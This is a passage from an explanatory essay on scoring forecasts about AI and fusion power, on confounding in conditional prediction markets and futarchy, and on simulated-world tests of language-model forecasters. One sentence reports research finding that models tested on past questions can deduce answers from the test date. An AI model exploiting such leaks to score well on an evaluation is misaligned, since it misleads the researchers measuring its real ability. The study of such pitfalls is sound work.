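The second forecaster wins under the log score whether the organisers ask one question or two. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the second forecaster wins with two questions and loses with one, although nobody's beliefs have changed. Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, showed that several common rules can reverse rankings in this way and that the log score is the only strictly proper rule whose scores for the parts always add up to the score for the whole. This makes the log score useful for a conditional tree, a branching set of questions in which each asks about an event given the answers to earlier ones. The total log score is the same however the organisers divide the tree into questions.

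The logarithmic rule has a related benefit in betting markets. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which anyone can change the current forecast and receives the difference between the new forecast's score and the old one's. A bet on B given A wins or loses only if A happens, so it carries no information about A. According to Hanson (2007), *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, only the logarithmic rule leaves the market's probability for A unchanged after such a bet. With a quadratic rule, the betting version of the Brier score, raising B given A from 40% to 80% in the example above would also lower A from 60% to 57%.

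### A race as three outcomes

The race question about AI and fusion resolves No if fusion comes first or if neither arrives by the deadline. A forecaster who gives 52% to AI first, 26% to fusion first and 22% to neither, as in the constant-rate model, therefore gets the same score as one who gives 52%, 1% and 47%, because both answer 52%. If the organisers instead ask for a probability for each of the three outcomes and fusion comes first, the first forecaster's log score is ln 0.26 = −1.35 and the second's is ln 0.01 = −4.61.

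Organisers also have to decide whether the score should depend on how a forecaster divided the probability among the outcomes that did not happen. If fusion comes first, forecasts of 52/26/22 and 37/26/37 get the same log score because both gave fusion 26%. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.87 and 0.82, because that rule favours an even split of the remainder. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that with more than two outcomes, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that ignores the split. A forecaster who put 22% on "neither" instead of 37% was arguably no more wrong about fusion winning, so the log score seems the better choice here.

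### Adding dates

A race question could ask for dates as well, so that forecasters give a probability to each technology arriving first in each year. Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, adapted the log score to forecasts of this kind. With the sign set so that higher is better, the score is

ln fⱼ(t) if technology j arrives first, in year t, and

ln (1 − F(c)) if nothing has arrived by year c, when observation ends.

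Here fⱼ(t) is the forecast probability that technology j arrives first in year t, and F(c) is the forecast probability that at least one technology has arrived by year c. If none has arrived by the deadline, the score therefore depends on the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome.

The constant-rate forecast gives these scores for a ten-year race. Its three probabilities before rounding are 51.8%, 25.9% and 22.3%.

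| Result | Probability without dates | Log score | Probability with dates | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, in year 4 | 51.8% | −0.66 | 5.9% | −2.83 |
| B first, in year 4 | 25.9% | −1.35 | 3.0% | −3.52 |
| Neither within ten years | 22.3% | −1.50 | 22.3% | −1.50 |

By the chain rule, the score of −2.83 is the sum of −0.66 for the chance that A would win within ten years and −2.17 for the 11% chance that, if it did, the win would come in year 4. The dated scores are lower only because the forecaster has spread the same probability over more outcomes, so they are comparable only with other dated scores.

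To show that the rule is proper, Guan calculated how much a forecaster loses on average by reporting a distribution other than the true one. The loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical.

The proof assumes that the time observation ends is independent of when the technologies arrive and which comes first. A deadline fixed in advance satisfies this. The assumption would fail if a platform closed its AI and fusion questions after a funding collapse made both technologies look remote, because the closures would then be a sign of late arrival.

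With a fixed deadline, the score doesn't depend on forecasts for later years, so two forecasters who agree up to 2045 and disagree about the 2060s get the same score. The score also can't test k, the speed-up that AI gives fusion, unless the organisers score the second arrival too. If AI arrives in year 4 and fusion one year later, scoring the second arrival adds −1.19 for a forecaster who assumed k = 10 and −3.05 for one who assumed that AI makes no difference. This log score uses the forecast's probability per year at the moment fusion arrives. If fusion has still not arrived by year 10, the six years of waiting add −3.0 for the first forecaster and only −0.3 for the second.

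Another rule suits organisers who ask only for the probabilities at one chosen date, such as the 52/26/22 forecast for year ten. Alberge, Maladière and colleagues (2024), in *Survival Models*, apply the log score to those probabilities and correct for races that observers lost track of. Suppose organisers follow many races, and 80% are still under observation after four years and 50% after ten. A race that AI won in year 4 then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and a race still open in year 10 counts twice. A race that observers lost track of before either technology arrived gets no weight, and the extra weight on the others makes up for it. The organisers need to know, or estimate well, how likely a race was to stay under observation.

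Alberge and colleagues assume that, given the known features of each case, dropping out is unrelated to the arrival times. Forecasting fusion separately and treating AI's arrival as a dropout breaks this assumption if the two are linked, and the result can be as misleading as in Tsiatis's animal example.

Organisers should also be careful about asking for an average date. According to *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026), organisers can properly score a median date or any other percentile when some events are still to come at the deadline, but no rule can properly score an average date. Two forecasts can agree on everything up to 2045 and still have very different averages, because one puts the late cases around 2060 and the other around 2600. A forecaster who thinks fusion may never arrive has no finite average date,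 but can still give a median if they think the chance that it arrives is above 50%.

### Scoring only the questions that have resolved

Questions that have resolved so far are a biased sample for grading forecasters. A question like "Will fusion arrive by 2045?" can resolve Yes at any time but can usually resolve No only in 2045, so the earliest answers are nearly all Yes.

If the ten-year race could be run many times, 36% of the runs would be settled within three years, with AI winning 67% of those and fusion 33%. Judged on these runs alone, a forecaster who had correctly given AI 52%, fusion 26% and neither 22% would appear to have badly overrated the chance of neither. If a fusion plant took at least five years to build, AI would win every race settled in the first five years, although its true chance of coming first would be only 80%.

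The ten-year window distorts the gaps between arrivals more. Suppose AI has no effect on fusion, and fusion arrives on average 20 years after AI. Among races where AI came first and both arrived within the window, the average gap is only 3.4 years. A historian who collected only these completed pairs would wrongly conclude that AI had greatly sped up fusion.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. Whenever the simulation stopped before every question had reached its scheduled end, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. Lehmann's real example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7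 was below 10%. This does not show that the forecasts were too low, because those for areas that have not yet had a large earthquake cannot be graded until 2038.

Even a few early resolutions can distort a track record. Lehmann collected every yes-or-no question that had resolved on Metaculus by August 2024. Only 35 of the 2,018 questions had scheduled resolution dates after that, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 made events appear to happen 1.47 percentage points more often for the same forecasts. Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.

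Taggart and colleagues found that the bias can rank the worse forecaster first. They tested forecasters with different amounts of information about when products would fail. One knew most of what determined each failure date and used it correctly. Another knew just as much but expected the remaining time to be half as long as it really was. After four months, 21% of the 10,000 simulated products had failed. On those products alone, the forecaster who predicted failures too early had a lower average error score, 0.24 against 0.32. When the score covered all the products up to a six-month deadline, the correct forecaster did better, with 0.23 against 0.28.

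That second score is the continuous ranked probability score, cut off at the deadline. For every date up to the deadline, it takes the Brier score of the forecast that the event will have happened by then, and adds these scores up. The choice of deadline can still affect how flawed forecasters rank against each other. In the same test, a well-informed forecaster whose predicted failure dates were always too late beat a less informed but unbiased one when the deadline was six months, but lost when it was twelve.

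The simplest remedy is to grade each question only after its scheduled end, even if the answer is known earlier. For technology questions this may mean waiting until 2045. Lehmann prefers to collect probabilities for each year from the start, so that in 2030 the organisers can grade everybody on their probabilities for the years up to 2030, including for races that are still open.

Timing also matters within a single question. Metaculus forecasters can update their predictions, and their final score is an average over time. If that average stopped when a question resolved, a forecaster on "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" could exploit it by starting near 100%, since only a Yes can come early, and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. Someone who held a score of +68 on a ten-year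 question that resolved Yes after two years would end up with about +14.

Researchers who test AI systems on past questions face another version of the same problem. If a model knows it is being tested in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, it can work out that the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found that a model could work out the answers this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one such test and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could already be checked.

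### Scoring an effect when history runs once

Suppose one forecaster gives fusion a 60% chance by 2040 if event A happens and 20% if it does not, while another gives 60% in both cases. The first forecaster's estimates imply that AI raises the chance by 40 percentage points, and the second's imply that it has no effect. If event A happens, they still get identical scores on the conditional pair, because their forecasts for the case without event A, where they differ, are not scored.

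Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about the conditions that could come about, and counterfactually correct if it is right about those that could not. Scores on real events test only the first. Scores can test both forecasts in a conditional pair across many similar cases if chance decides which condition each case gets and both conditions occur. Suppose a trial like the earlier one with 40 fusion teams uses a lottery to give ten of them the AI system, and forecasters predict a team's chance of meeting its milestones with and without it. Dividing each score by the probability of the condition makes the ten teams with the AI count four times each and the other 30 count 1.33 times each, so both forecasts carry equal weight. The organisers know these probabilities because they ran the lottery. A forecaster who reported the wrong effect for this AI system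 would lose points on average.

Organisers can't use a lottery to decide whether the world gets research-capable AI, but they can ask about signs that it had an effect, such as whether the first working plant will use a magnet that an AI system designed. A Yes would be weak evidence that the AI made the plant arrive sooner, since engineers might have designed an equally good magnet themselves at about the same time. Organisers can also use methods that don't depend on real-world outcomes, such as running a simulated world with and without the AI or grading forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts.

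## Do conditional market prices show cause and effect?

Scoring can test a forecast of what happens after the AI arrives, but not a forecast for a world without it. In prediction markets, where people bet on future events, traders can price both cases before anyone knows which will happen. Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that governments could choose policies by comparing such conditional prices. Critics reply that the two prices can differ widely even when the policy has no effect.

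### How one trade works

A contract in a prediction market pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 52 cents corresponds to a probability of about 52%. A conditional market also refunds traders if its condition is not met. For example, suppose a trader buys 100 contracts at 52 cents each on "If event A happens by 31 December 2032, will event B happen by 31 December 2040?" If A does not happen by its deadline, the trader gets the $52 back. If A does, the trader receives $100 if B happens by its deadline and nothing if it does not.

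If the AI has not arrived by the end of 2032, the trader gets the $52 back. If it has arrived by then and a fusion plant runs by 2040, the trader collects $100, a profit of $48. If the AI has arrived but no fusion plant runs by 2040, the trader loses the $52.

Say the trader believes fusion has a 60% chance if the AI arrives. The average profit if it does arrive is then 0.6 × $48 − 0.4 × $52 = $8. As with the scores of cancelled questions, a low chance that the AI arrives shrinks the overall average profit but does not turn it into a loss. The trader expects a profit whenever their P(B | A) is above the price, so trading pushes the price towards traders' estimates of P(B | A).

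Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to get the same number without refunds. The market sells one contract for each combination of the two events. If "AI and fusion" trades at 26 cents and "AI, with or without fusion" at 50 cents, the implied chance of fusion given the AI is 26 ÷ 50, or 52%.

A second market, which refunds everyone if the AI arrives, gives the chance of fusion without it. Suppose its price is 28 cents. Prices of 52 and 28 cents match the earlier example where computing power helped both technologies and the AI did nothing for fusion. Traders who knew these causes would still pay these prices. The chance of fusion if somebody brought the AI about is 40%, but a trader who refused to pay more than 40 cents in the first market would be passing up a profit.

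### A market that everyone understands and that still misleads

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 LessWrong post by Anders_H, works through an example in which American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and fear a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-Un. The voters set up a market to find out whether electing Clinton would make an attack more likely. Kim may lose power to a rival who would not attack. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states.

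| State | Kim overthrown | Winner if nobody intervenes | Nuclear attack, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No |

In every state, the winner has no effect on whether an attack happens. If somebody forced either Clinton or Bush to win, the chance of an attack would be two in seven. But if nobody intervenes, Clinton wins in states 1, 2 and 5, and an attack follows in one of those three. Bush wins in states 3, 4, 6 and 7, and an attack follows in one of those four.

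A contract that pays $100 if Clinton wins and an attack follows is worth $14.29, and one that pays $100 if she wins and no attack follows is worth $28.57. Dividing the first price by the sum of the two gives a one-in-three chance of an attack if Clinton wins. The same calculation for Bush gives one in four. Voters who compared the prices would choose Bush to reduce the risk, but electing him would not reduce it. They would choose him even if his election raised the risk by five percentage points, because the prices would then imply a 30% chance of an attack under Bush and 33% under Clinton.

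The common cause is whether Kim stays in power. Clinton wins in half the states of the world where he stays and in only one third of the others, so her victory is evidence that he stays in power.

Other links between two events can mislead in the same way. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, imagines a treaty to cut carbon emissions that has no effect on them. If emissions rise, frightened voters demand the treaty. A market would then give rising emissions a higher chance with the treaty than without it, because its passage is a sign that emissions have already risen. The post also discusses a real market, run with play money, on the war in Ukraine. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over the country, and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the obvious explanation, that a no-fly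 zone would lead to clashes and escalation, was probably right. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and aggressive leaders might have started a nuclear war by some other route.

A conditional price can misstate the size of the effect even when A does cause B. The LessWrong post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* gives the example of an invented law that promotes Crocs shoes. Without the law, there is a 5% chance that Americans buy at least 100,000 pairs. The law will raise this chance by either three or five points, with equal probability, and the president will sign it only if a study finds that the increase would be five points. The market price given the law is therefore 10%. If the president imposed the law without waiting for the study, the chance would be 9%.

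AI could easily produce this last pattern. If companies pay for research-capable AI only after early versions have proved useful in physics laboratories, its arrival will be a sign that it is unusually helpful to fusion. The conditional price will then overstate how much the AI would help fusion if somebody built it regardless of those early results.

### Letting the prices decide

Decision markets advise on a choice by estimating the outcome under each option. Hanson first posted the idea in April 1996, according to his Overcoming Bias blog post *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls their use in government futarchy. A futarchy would adopt a policy if the market predicted better results with it than without it, on an agreed measure such as national income. Futarchy is in use on a small scale, with decision markets governing $50.5 million across 22 DAOs (online organisations that manage shared funds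 through software), according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026).

Hanson accepts that conditional prices can differ from effects, and calls the problem decision selection bias. It arises when the people who make the decision know something that the prices do not reflect. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he illustrates it with a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a two-in-three chance that the shares would be worth $60 if he is dismissed and $50 if he is kept, and a one-in-three chance that they would be worth $80 if he is dismissed and $90 if he is kept. Dismissal is better on average, by $66.67 to $63.33. But a board that knows which case it is in will dismiss him only in the first and keep him only in the second. Traders who expect this will price the shares at $60 given dismissal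 and $90 given no dismissal, which makes dismissal look much worse even though it is better on average.

He therefore recommends letting board members trade, so that the price reflects what they know. The board should also announce exactly when it will decide and use prices from just before then, so that no new information can arrive between the price and the decision. Better still, it should let the prices determine the decision.

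Hanson also thinks the problem is rare, because the bias mostly disappears when he draws other relationships between a company's value with its chief executive and its value without them. But his diagrams show assumed cases, and he has no data on how often real boards face the ones where the bias is large.

Dynomight had already objected that letting the price determine the decision creates its own distortion. Suppose a blogger will read a banned commenter's appeal only if a market gives it more than a 25% chance of success. The price is 30%, and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If the trader is right, others will probably notice too, the price will fall below 25% and the trader's bet will be cancelled. If the trader is wrong, the price will stay up and the bet will lose money. So the trader does not bet, and the price stays too high.

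### A test with two coins

In 2025 Dynomight turned this objection into a thought experiment about coins, and Bolton Bailey ran it as a pair of real markets. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's account of the design and the result.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market whose contracts pay $1 if that coin lands heads. The organisers reveal which way coin B lands 24 hours before the markets close. When the markets close, they flip the coin with the higher price and cancel the other coin's market.

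Everyone knew that coin A was more likely to land heads, so a decision-maker who had to choose before the reveal should have picked it. Yet before the reveal, traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's. If B turned out to be the heads coin, its price would jump, the organisers would flip it, and every contract on it would pay $1. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse, the organisers would flip A instead, and holders of B would get a refund. A contract on B was therefore worth almost $1, even though B had only a 59% chance of being the heads coin. If traders expected the final prices to pick the wrong coin 5% of the time, the fair price would still be 96 cents.

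By the time the markets closed, the prices did reflect what would happen if the organisers flipped each coin. Dynomight replied that a small change to the rules would make the error affect the decision. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 they settle the markets at once, on a 2 they reveal coin B, and on any other number they do nothing. Settlement is then as likely to come before the reveal as after it. If the organisers flip B whenever settlement comes first, a contract on B is worth 59 ÷ 79.5, or 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A, so the prices would lead them to flip B, the worse coin.

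Hanson worked through both games and agreed that the prices would be far too high. He thinks both follow the same avoidable sequence, in which traders set a price, information comes out, and then somebody decides. An organiser who doesn't know when the decision will be made could hold a market just before each possible time, with the options of flipping A, flipping B or waiting. The coin test shows that traders notice and exploit the bias, which theory alone could not establish. The size of the bias in ordinary decisions remains unknown from this test, because Dynomight designed the coins to make it as large as possible.

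### Choosing at random

If chance alone, such as a coin flip, decides whether A happens, no other cause of B can influence A. P(B | A) then equals P(B | do(A)), the probability of B when somebody brings A about. Researchers randomise drug trials for the same reason.

Market prices cannot guide a decision that is always made by coin toss, so in a 2022 post Dynomight suggests randomising only occasionally. The organisers roll a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, they refund all bets and decide however they like, including by following the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Traders can win or lose only when the decision is random, so they have to bet on what each option would cause.

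This method weakens traders' incentives, because a bet on one option counts only if the die shows 20 and the coin picks that option, which happens 2.5% of the time. A trader who spots a 10-cent error can expect to make only a quarter of a cent per contract. The usual remedy is to divide each score by the chance of selection, as in the lottery among fusion teams. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that this makes honest forecasts each expert's best choice, as long as every option has some chance of selection. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the remedy to bets on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. If every study has the same 5% chance of being repeated, a bet on one pays 20 times as much when the repeat takes place.

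The EDT in the title of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to the critics on LessWrong, is evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever act would be the best news about the world, regardless of what the act causes. The reply goes further by proposing to cancel the market 99.9% of the time and choose at random in the remaining 0.1%. An organiser who would normally put up $10,000 to attract informed traders must then offer $10 million, but will almost always get it back. The writer estimates that an insurer could provide the money for about $10,010. Commenters doubted this, since somebody has to keep the $10 million available while the market runs. One suggested running 1,000 markets on different questions and letting only one count, so that the same money could back them all.

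The same post argues that people who sometimes act unpredictably already give ordinary markets some of the randomness that a causal price needs. Its example is President Trump's tariff announcement. Share prices fell by only about a tenth of what the writer thinks permanent tariffs would have caused, because traders expected the government to respond to the fall. Prices still fell a lot because he might have ignored the drop. It is unclear how much randomness such people provide, and their behaviour is not random in the required sense if it depends on the state of the world.

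*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that randomising also means sometimes doing what the market predicts will turn out worse. Hanson's less harmful version is to randomly reject 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved, since leaving things alone is usually better than adopting a bad policy. Bets conditional on rejection would then have to count only when the rejection was random, because the other rejections would still carry the selection bias. If the market approves half of all proposals, fewer than 5% of rejections would be random.

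### Why nobody can randomise the arrival of a technology

Hanson's remedies suit a board that meets on a known date. Research-capable AI, if it arrives, will come from the work of thousands of people at competing companies. No one can announce the date in advance, and most of the information that will determine the date does not exist yet, so traders have to set prices before that information appears.

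Randomisation also works only if whoever makes the decision agrees to it. A commenter on the LessWrong reply gave the example of someone who wants to know how a lawsuit by Apple would turn out but cannot make Apple decide whether to sue by tossing a coin. Another pointed out that nobody can choose to succeed at something difficult. An organisation can toss a coin to decide whether to attempt research-capable AI, but the attempt may fail.

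The nearest usable version would randomise something that makes the AI more likely. Suppose a government committed itself to tossing a coin over a large AI research programme, and markets gave these prices:

| | Event A by 2032 | Event B by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 50 cents | 44 cents |
| Without it | 30 cents | 40 cents |

The programme adds 20 percentage points to the AI's chance and four to fusion's. If it helps fusion only by bringing the AI into existence, then in the futures where the AI arrives only because of the programme, the AI raises fusion's chance by 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Statisticians call a programme that meets this condition an instrument. The condition would be hard to defend here, because fusion engineers could use the programme's computers for their own simulations whether or not the AI arrived.

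### What can partly replace a coin toss

Organisers can also ask traders to condition on the suspected common cause. Anders_H and Dynomight both describe this approach, and neither likes it. If the suspected cause is computing power, the organisers would open four markets on fusion, one for each combination of AI or no AI and plentiful or scarce computing power, and a fifth on computing power itself. In the earlier example, the price would be the same with or without the AI at either level of computing power, so the AI's estimated effect would correctly be zero.

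The method requires conditioning on every common cause. In Pearl's terms, *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) says that the bias vanishes if the things conditioned on block every back-door path, which is a chain of influence that links the two events through something that affects A. A factor that nobody can observe, such as how fast science in general is about to move, still affects the price. Each added yes-or-no factor also doubles the number of markets, so five factors would require 64, at most one of which would pay out. One commenter on Anders_H's post replied that far fewer markets would be enough if most of the factors did not affect one another.

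The timing of the measurement matters too. If the AI arrives in 2031, it is reasonable to condition on computing power in 2028 but not in 2035. By 2035 the AI may have designed the chips, so conditioning on that year's figure would hide any help the AI gave to fusion by increasing computing power.

Another approach is to use cases where chance nearly decides the outcome. Hanson has proposed election markets that count only if the vote is very close, because the winner is then almost random. For a technology, forecasters can compare nearby arrival dates, for example fusion's chances if the AI arrives after four years and if it arrives after five. Worlds where the AI arrives one year apart should resemble each other far more than worlds with and without it.

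The deadline for fusion matters a lot. The fast and slow worlds described earlier, where the AI has no effect, show how much bias remains, and the constant-rate model with a tenfold speed-up shows how large the real effect is.

| Fusion's chance | AI after four years | AI after five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By year six, no effect | 48% | 45% | 3 points |
| By year six, tenfold speed-up | 70% | 53% | 17 points |
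| By year ten, no effect | 63% | 60% | 3 points |
| By year ten, tenfold speed-up | 96% | 94% | 2 points |

If the deadline is soon after the AI arrives, the real effect is much larger than the bias. If the deadline is year ten, the effect is too small to distinguish from the bias, because a fusion programme running at ten times the speed will almost certainly have finished whichever year the AI came. It would also be hard to attract traders to markets conditional on the AI arriving in a particular year. In the constant-rate model, the AI has only a 6% chance of arriving during the fifth year, so a market conditional on that would refund its traders 94% of the time.

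Gap questions, such as whether fusion will follow within five years of the AI, avoid part of the problem. They count only fusion plants that come after the AI, so fusion power can't have helped to produce it. With a steady rate of 5% a year and no help from the AI, the chance of fusion within five years is 22%. A tenfold speed-up raises it to 92%, so a price above 90 cents would be strong evidence that traders expect a large effect.

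A moderate price is harder to interpret. If the AI doubled fusion's rate, the chance would be 39%. In the fast and slow worlds, where the AI has no effect on fusion, the chance would be 37% for an AI that arrived after four years, because its arrival would suggest a fast world. Organisers could tell the two explanations apart by asking the gap question separately for each state of the common cause. If the AI doubles fusion's rate and computing power is irrelevant, the price should be near 39 cents in both markets. If the AI has no effect and computing power separates the fast world from the slow one, the price should be about 53 cents in the fast world and 7 cents in the slow one.

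## Controlled tests of conditional forecasting

Market prices could show what traders expect AI to do for fusion, but not whether the traders are right. In a computer simulation, researchers can learn the true chance of an event with and without its suspected cause by rerunning the same world as often as they like.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 AI language models on simulated worlds. Most of the team work at the Forecasting Research Institute. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, proposed a similar test in 2017. Forecasters would read reports on computer-played games of Civilization, and the organisers would score their "what if" forecasts by rerunning the games.

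### Rerunning the same world

Lee and colleagues run a simulated world up to a chosen moment, save its complete state and write a report on it. A model reads the report and answers questions about what happens next. The researchers then restart the world 1,000 times from the saved state with different random numbers. If an event happens in 370 of the reruns, its true chance is about 37%, give or take three percentage points.

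Because the researchers know the true chance, they can also subtract the part of the Brier score that comes from the event's unpredictability, which leaves (forecast − true chance)². A model that gives 50% to the 37% event has an error of 0.13² = 0.017, whatever happens in any single run.

The reruns also separate the two meanings of "if A happens". For a revealed condition, the researchers tell the model one true fact about the period after the report and ask the question again. The right answer, P(B | A), comes from counting only the reruns in which that fact held. For an imposed condition, they change the saved world, for example by vaccinating people, and rerun it to get P(B | do(A)).

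If computing power varied between reruns and was the only link between the two technologies, as in the earlier example, fusion would have a 52% chance when the AI's arrival was revealed and a 40% chance when it was imposed.

### Revealed facts in a strategy game

Lee and colleagues tested revealed conditions in FreeCiv, a free version of Civilization in which five computer-controlled civilizations found cities, fight wars and discover technologies. They played eight games to turn 60 and continued each one from there 1,000 times to turn 210. They asked a model a question, gave it one fact about turns 61 to 90, and asked the question again. One question was whether two civilizations would reach a cease-fire by turn 120, and the fact was that a third had gained at least four cities.

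There were 400 such pairs of fact and question. When a fact changed the true chance by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at judging how far to move. Across all pairs, the facts changed the true chance by seven points on average, while the models changed their forecasts by about 17.

An exaggerated move can help or hurt, depending on the starting point. Suppose the true chance given the fact is 47%. A model that moves up 17 points from 25% ends at 42%, much closer than before, while one that moves up 17 points from 45% ends at 62%, much further away. In the game, the helpful and harmful moves roughly cancelled out. The models' average error was 0.002 higher than if they had kept their first answers, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, and only seven of the 24 models improved.

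The models' forecasts worsened most when the fact concerned the same quantity as the question, for example when the models learned that a civilization had lost three cities and then forecast its number of cities. On these 56 pairs, 23 of the 24 models did worse after learning the fact. On the other 344 pairs, the models improved slightly, by 0.006.

No model did as well as a simple rule that ignored the news. The rule answered each question with the average true chance of the same question in the other seven games, and its error was 0.064. The models' average error was 0.119, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, had an error of 0.089. The rule had an advantage, because the models had not seen the other games. But someone who knew each event's true chance before the news, and then ignored the news, would have had an error of only 0.015, so most of the models' error came from poor starting forecasts.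 The same could easily happen with technologies, because a forecaster who is badly wrong about fusion's prospects in general will also be wrong about its prospects given AI, however sensibly they reason about the AI.

Some of the game's unconditional questions resemble technology races. Models did fairly well at judging which of two civilizations would be ahead on a measure such as population or number of technologies, with an average error of 0.067. They did much worse, at 0.175, when asked whether a named civilization would finish a particular wonder, a great building that only one civilization can complete, by a given turn. Errors about pace probably explain part of the gap. A forecaster who thinks the whole game will develop too slowly underestimates both civilizations, so it can still compare them correctly, but it will underestimate the chance that either one meets a deadline.

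### An imposed vaccine in an epidemic

To test forecasts under imposed conditions, the researchers used Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease from person to person. Each of the four simulated regions had 5,000 people, who met about six others a day. The regions differed only in how easily the disease spread. At the start of the epidemic, an infected person would infect an average of 1.8 others in the slowest region and 3.9 in the fastest.

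The report covered the first 20 days and listed the disease's properties. Models forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and by day 60, giving five percentiles for each. The imposed version added one passage announcing that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21, and that the vaccine would cut the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

The table gives the median number of new infections between day 20 and day 60 in the reruns.

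| Region | Infected by day 20 | No vaccine | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest spread | 431 | 2,824 | 1,383 | 494 | 55 |
| Fastest spread | 3,994 | 866 | 656 | 450 | 139 |

Vaccinating 90% of people prevents about 2,800 infections in the region with the slowest spread and about 700 in the one with the fastest, where most people have already caught the disease by day 20. Similarly, a very effective technology can make little difference if it arrives late.

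All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. All but one also did better than they would have by repeating their own no-vaccine forecasts. More capable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between accuracy and place on Epoch AI's index of general ability. With only 23 models, the plausible range for that correlation is 0.34 to 0.85.

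Most models still made poor use of the report. For the version without a vaccine, Lee and colleagues put the report's numbers into the standard textbook epidemic equations, and the result beat 17 of the 24 models. The researchers had set each model to its lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped. When they let seven models reason more on a set of FreeCiv questions, five improved slightly.

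These scores do not measure how well a model estimated the vaccine's effect, because the researchers scored only the forecasts of infections. A model that predicts 300 too many infections both with and without the vaccine gets both forecasts wrong but the number of infections prevented exactly right. The researchers could also have scored the predicted difference between the two cases, since they had reruns of both.

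In a side test that more closely resembled a race, the researchers asked whether one region would have had more cases than another by day 40 or day 60. Without a vaccine, the region ahead on day 20 always stayed ahead, and every model put most of the probability on that outcome. With 90% of the leading region vaccinated, the other region always overtook it, and seven of the 24 models did worse on those questions than if they had answered 50% every time. Lee and colleagues left this test out of their main results because a simple rule solves it, but it shows that some models could follow a trend and still fail to predict that an intervention would reverse it.

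### From simulated worlds to technologies

In the epidemic, the report stated how well the vaccine worked. The models had to predict the consequences of a known effect in a world with known rules. With AI and fusion, the size of the effect is the main dispute. Someone could simulate the two technologies 1,000 times, but they would first have to choose k, the factor by which AI speeds up fusion, and the simulations would only show what follows from that choice.

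The game is a closer match to technology forecasting because its report leaves out much of what matters and a fact affects the outcome through the decisions of several rivals. The models' failure to gain from the facts in the game should therefore count for more than their success with the vaccine. Some of that failure was unavoidable, though, because the true chances depend on the complete saved game and the models saw only the report. The two tests also differ in subject, questions and scoring, so they do not show that models handle imposed conditions better than revealed ones.

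The models made at least one of the same errors on real data as in the game FreeCiv, setting their 75th percentiles too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about a quarter of the time, but in FreeCiv they did so 56% of the time for forecasts 150 turns ahead. When Lee and colleagues gave models historical records of measles in American states, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time. If the error extends to technology, which the researchers did not test, models will underestimate the chance of unusually fast progress.

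It is also unclear whether the simulations measure forecasting skill in particular. The models' ranking on the simulations correlated strongly with their ranking on Metaculus' live test of AI forecasters (0.90), but much less with their ranking on the older ForecastBench, which uses real events (0.37). After adjustment for general ability, none of the correlations was clearly different from zero.

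### Checking that answers fit together

Researchers can test whether forecasts about real technologies are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without waiting to see what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives fusion a 52% chance of arriving by 2040 if the AI arrives and a 28% chance if it does not. The overall chance of fusion must then lie between 28% and 52%, so a forecast of 55% would be incoherent. If the forecaster gives the AI a 50% chance of arriving, the overall chance of fusion must be 40%.

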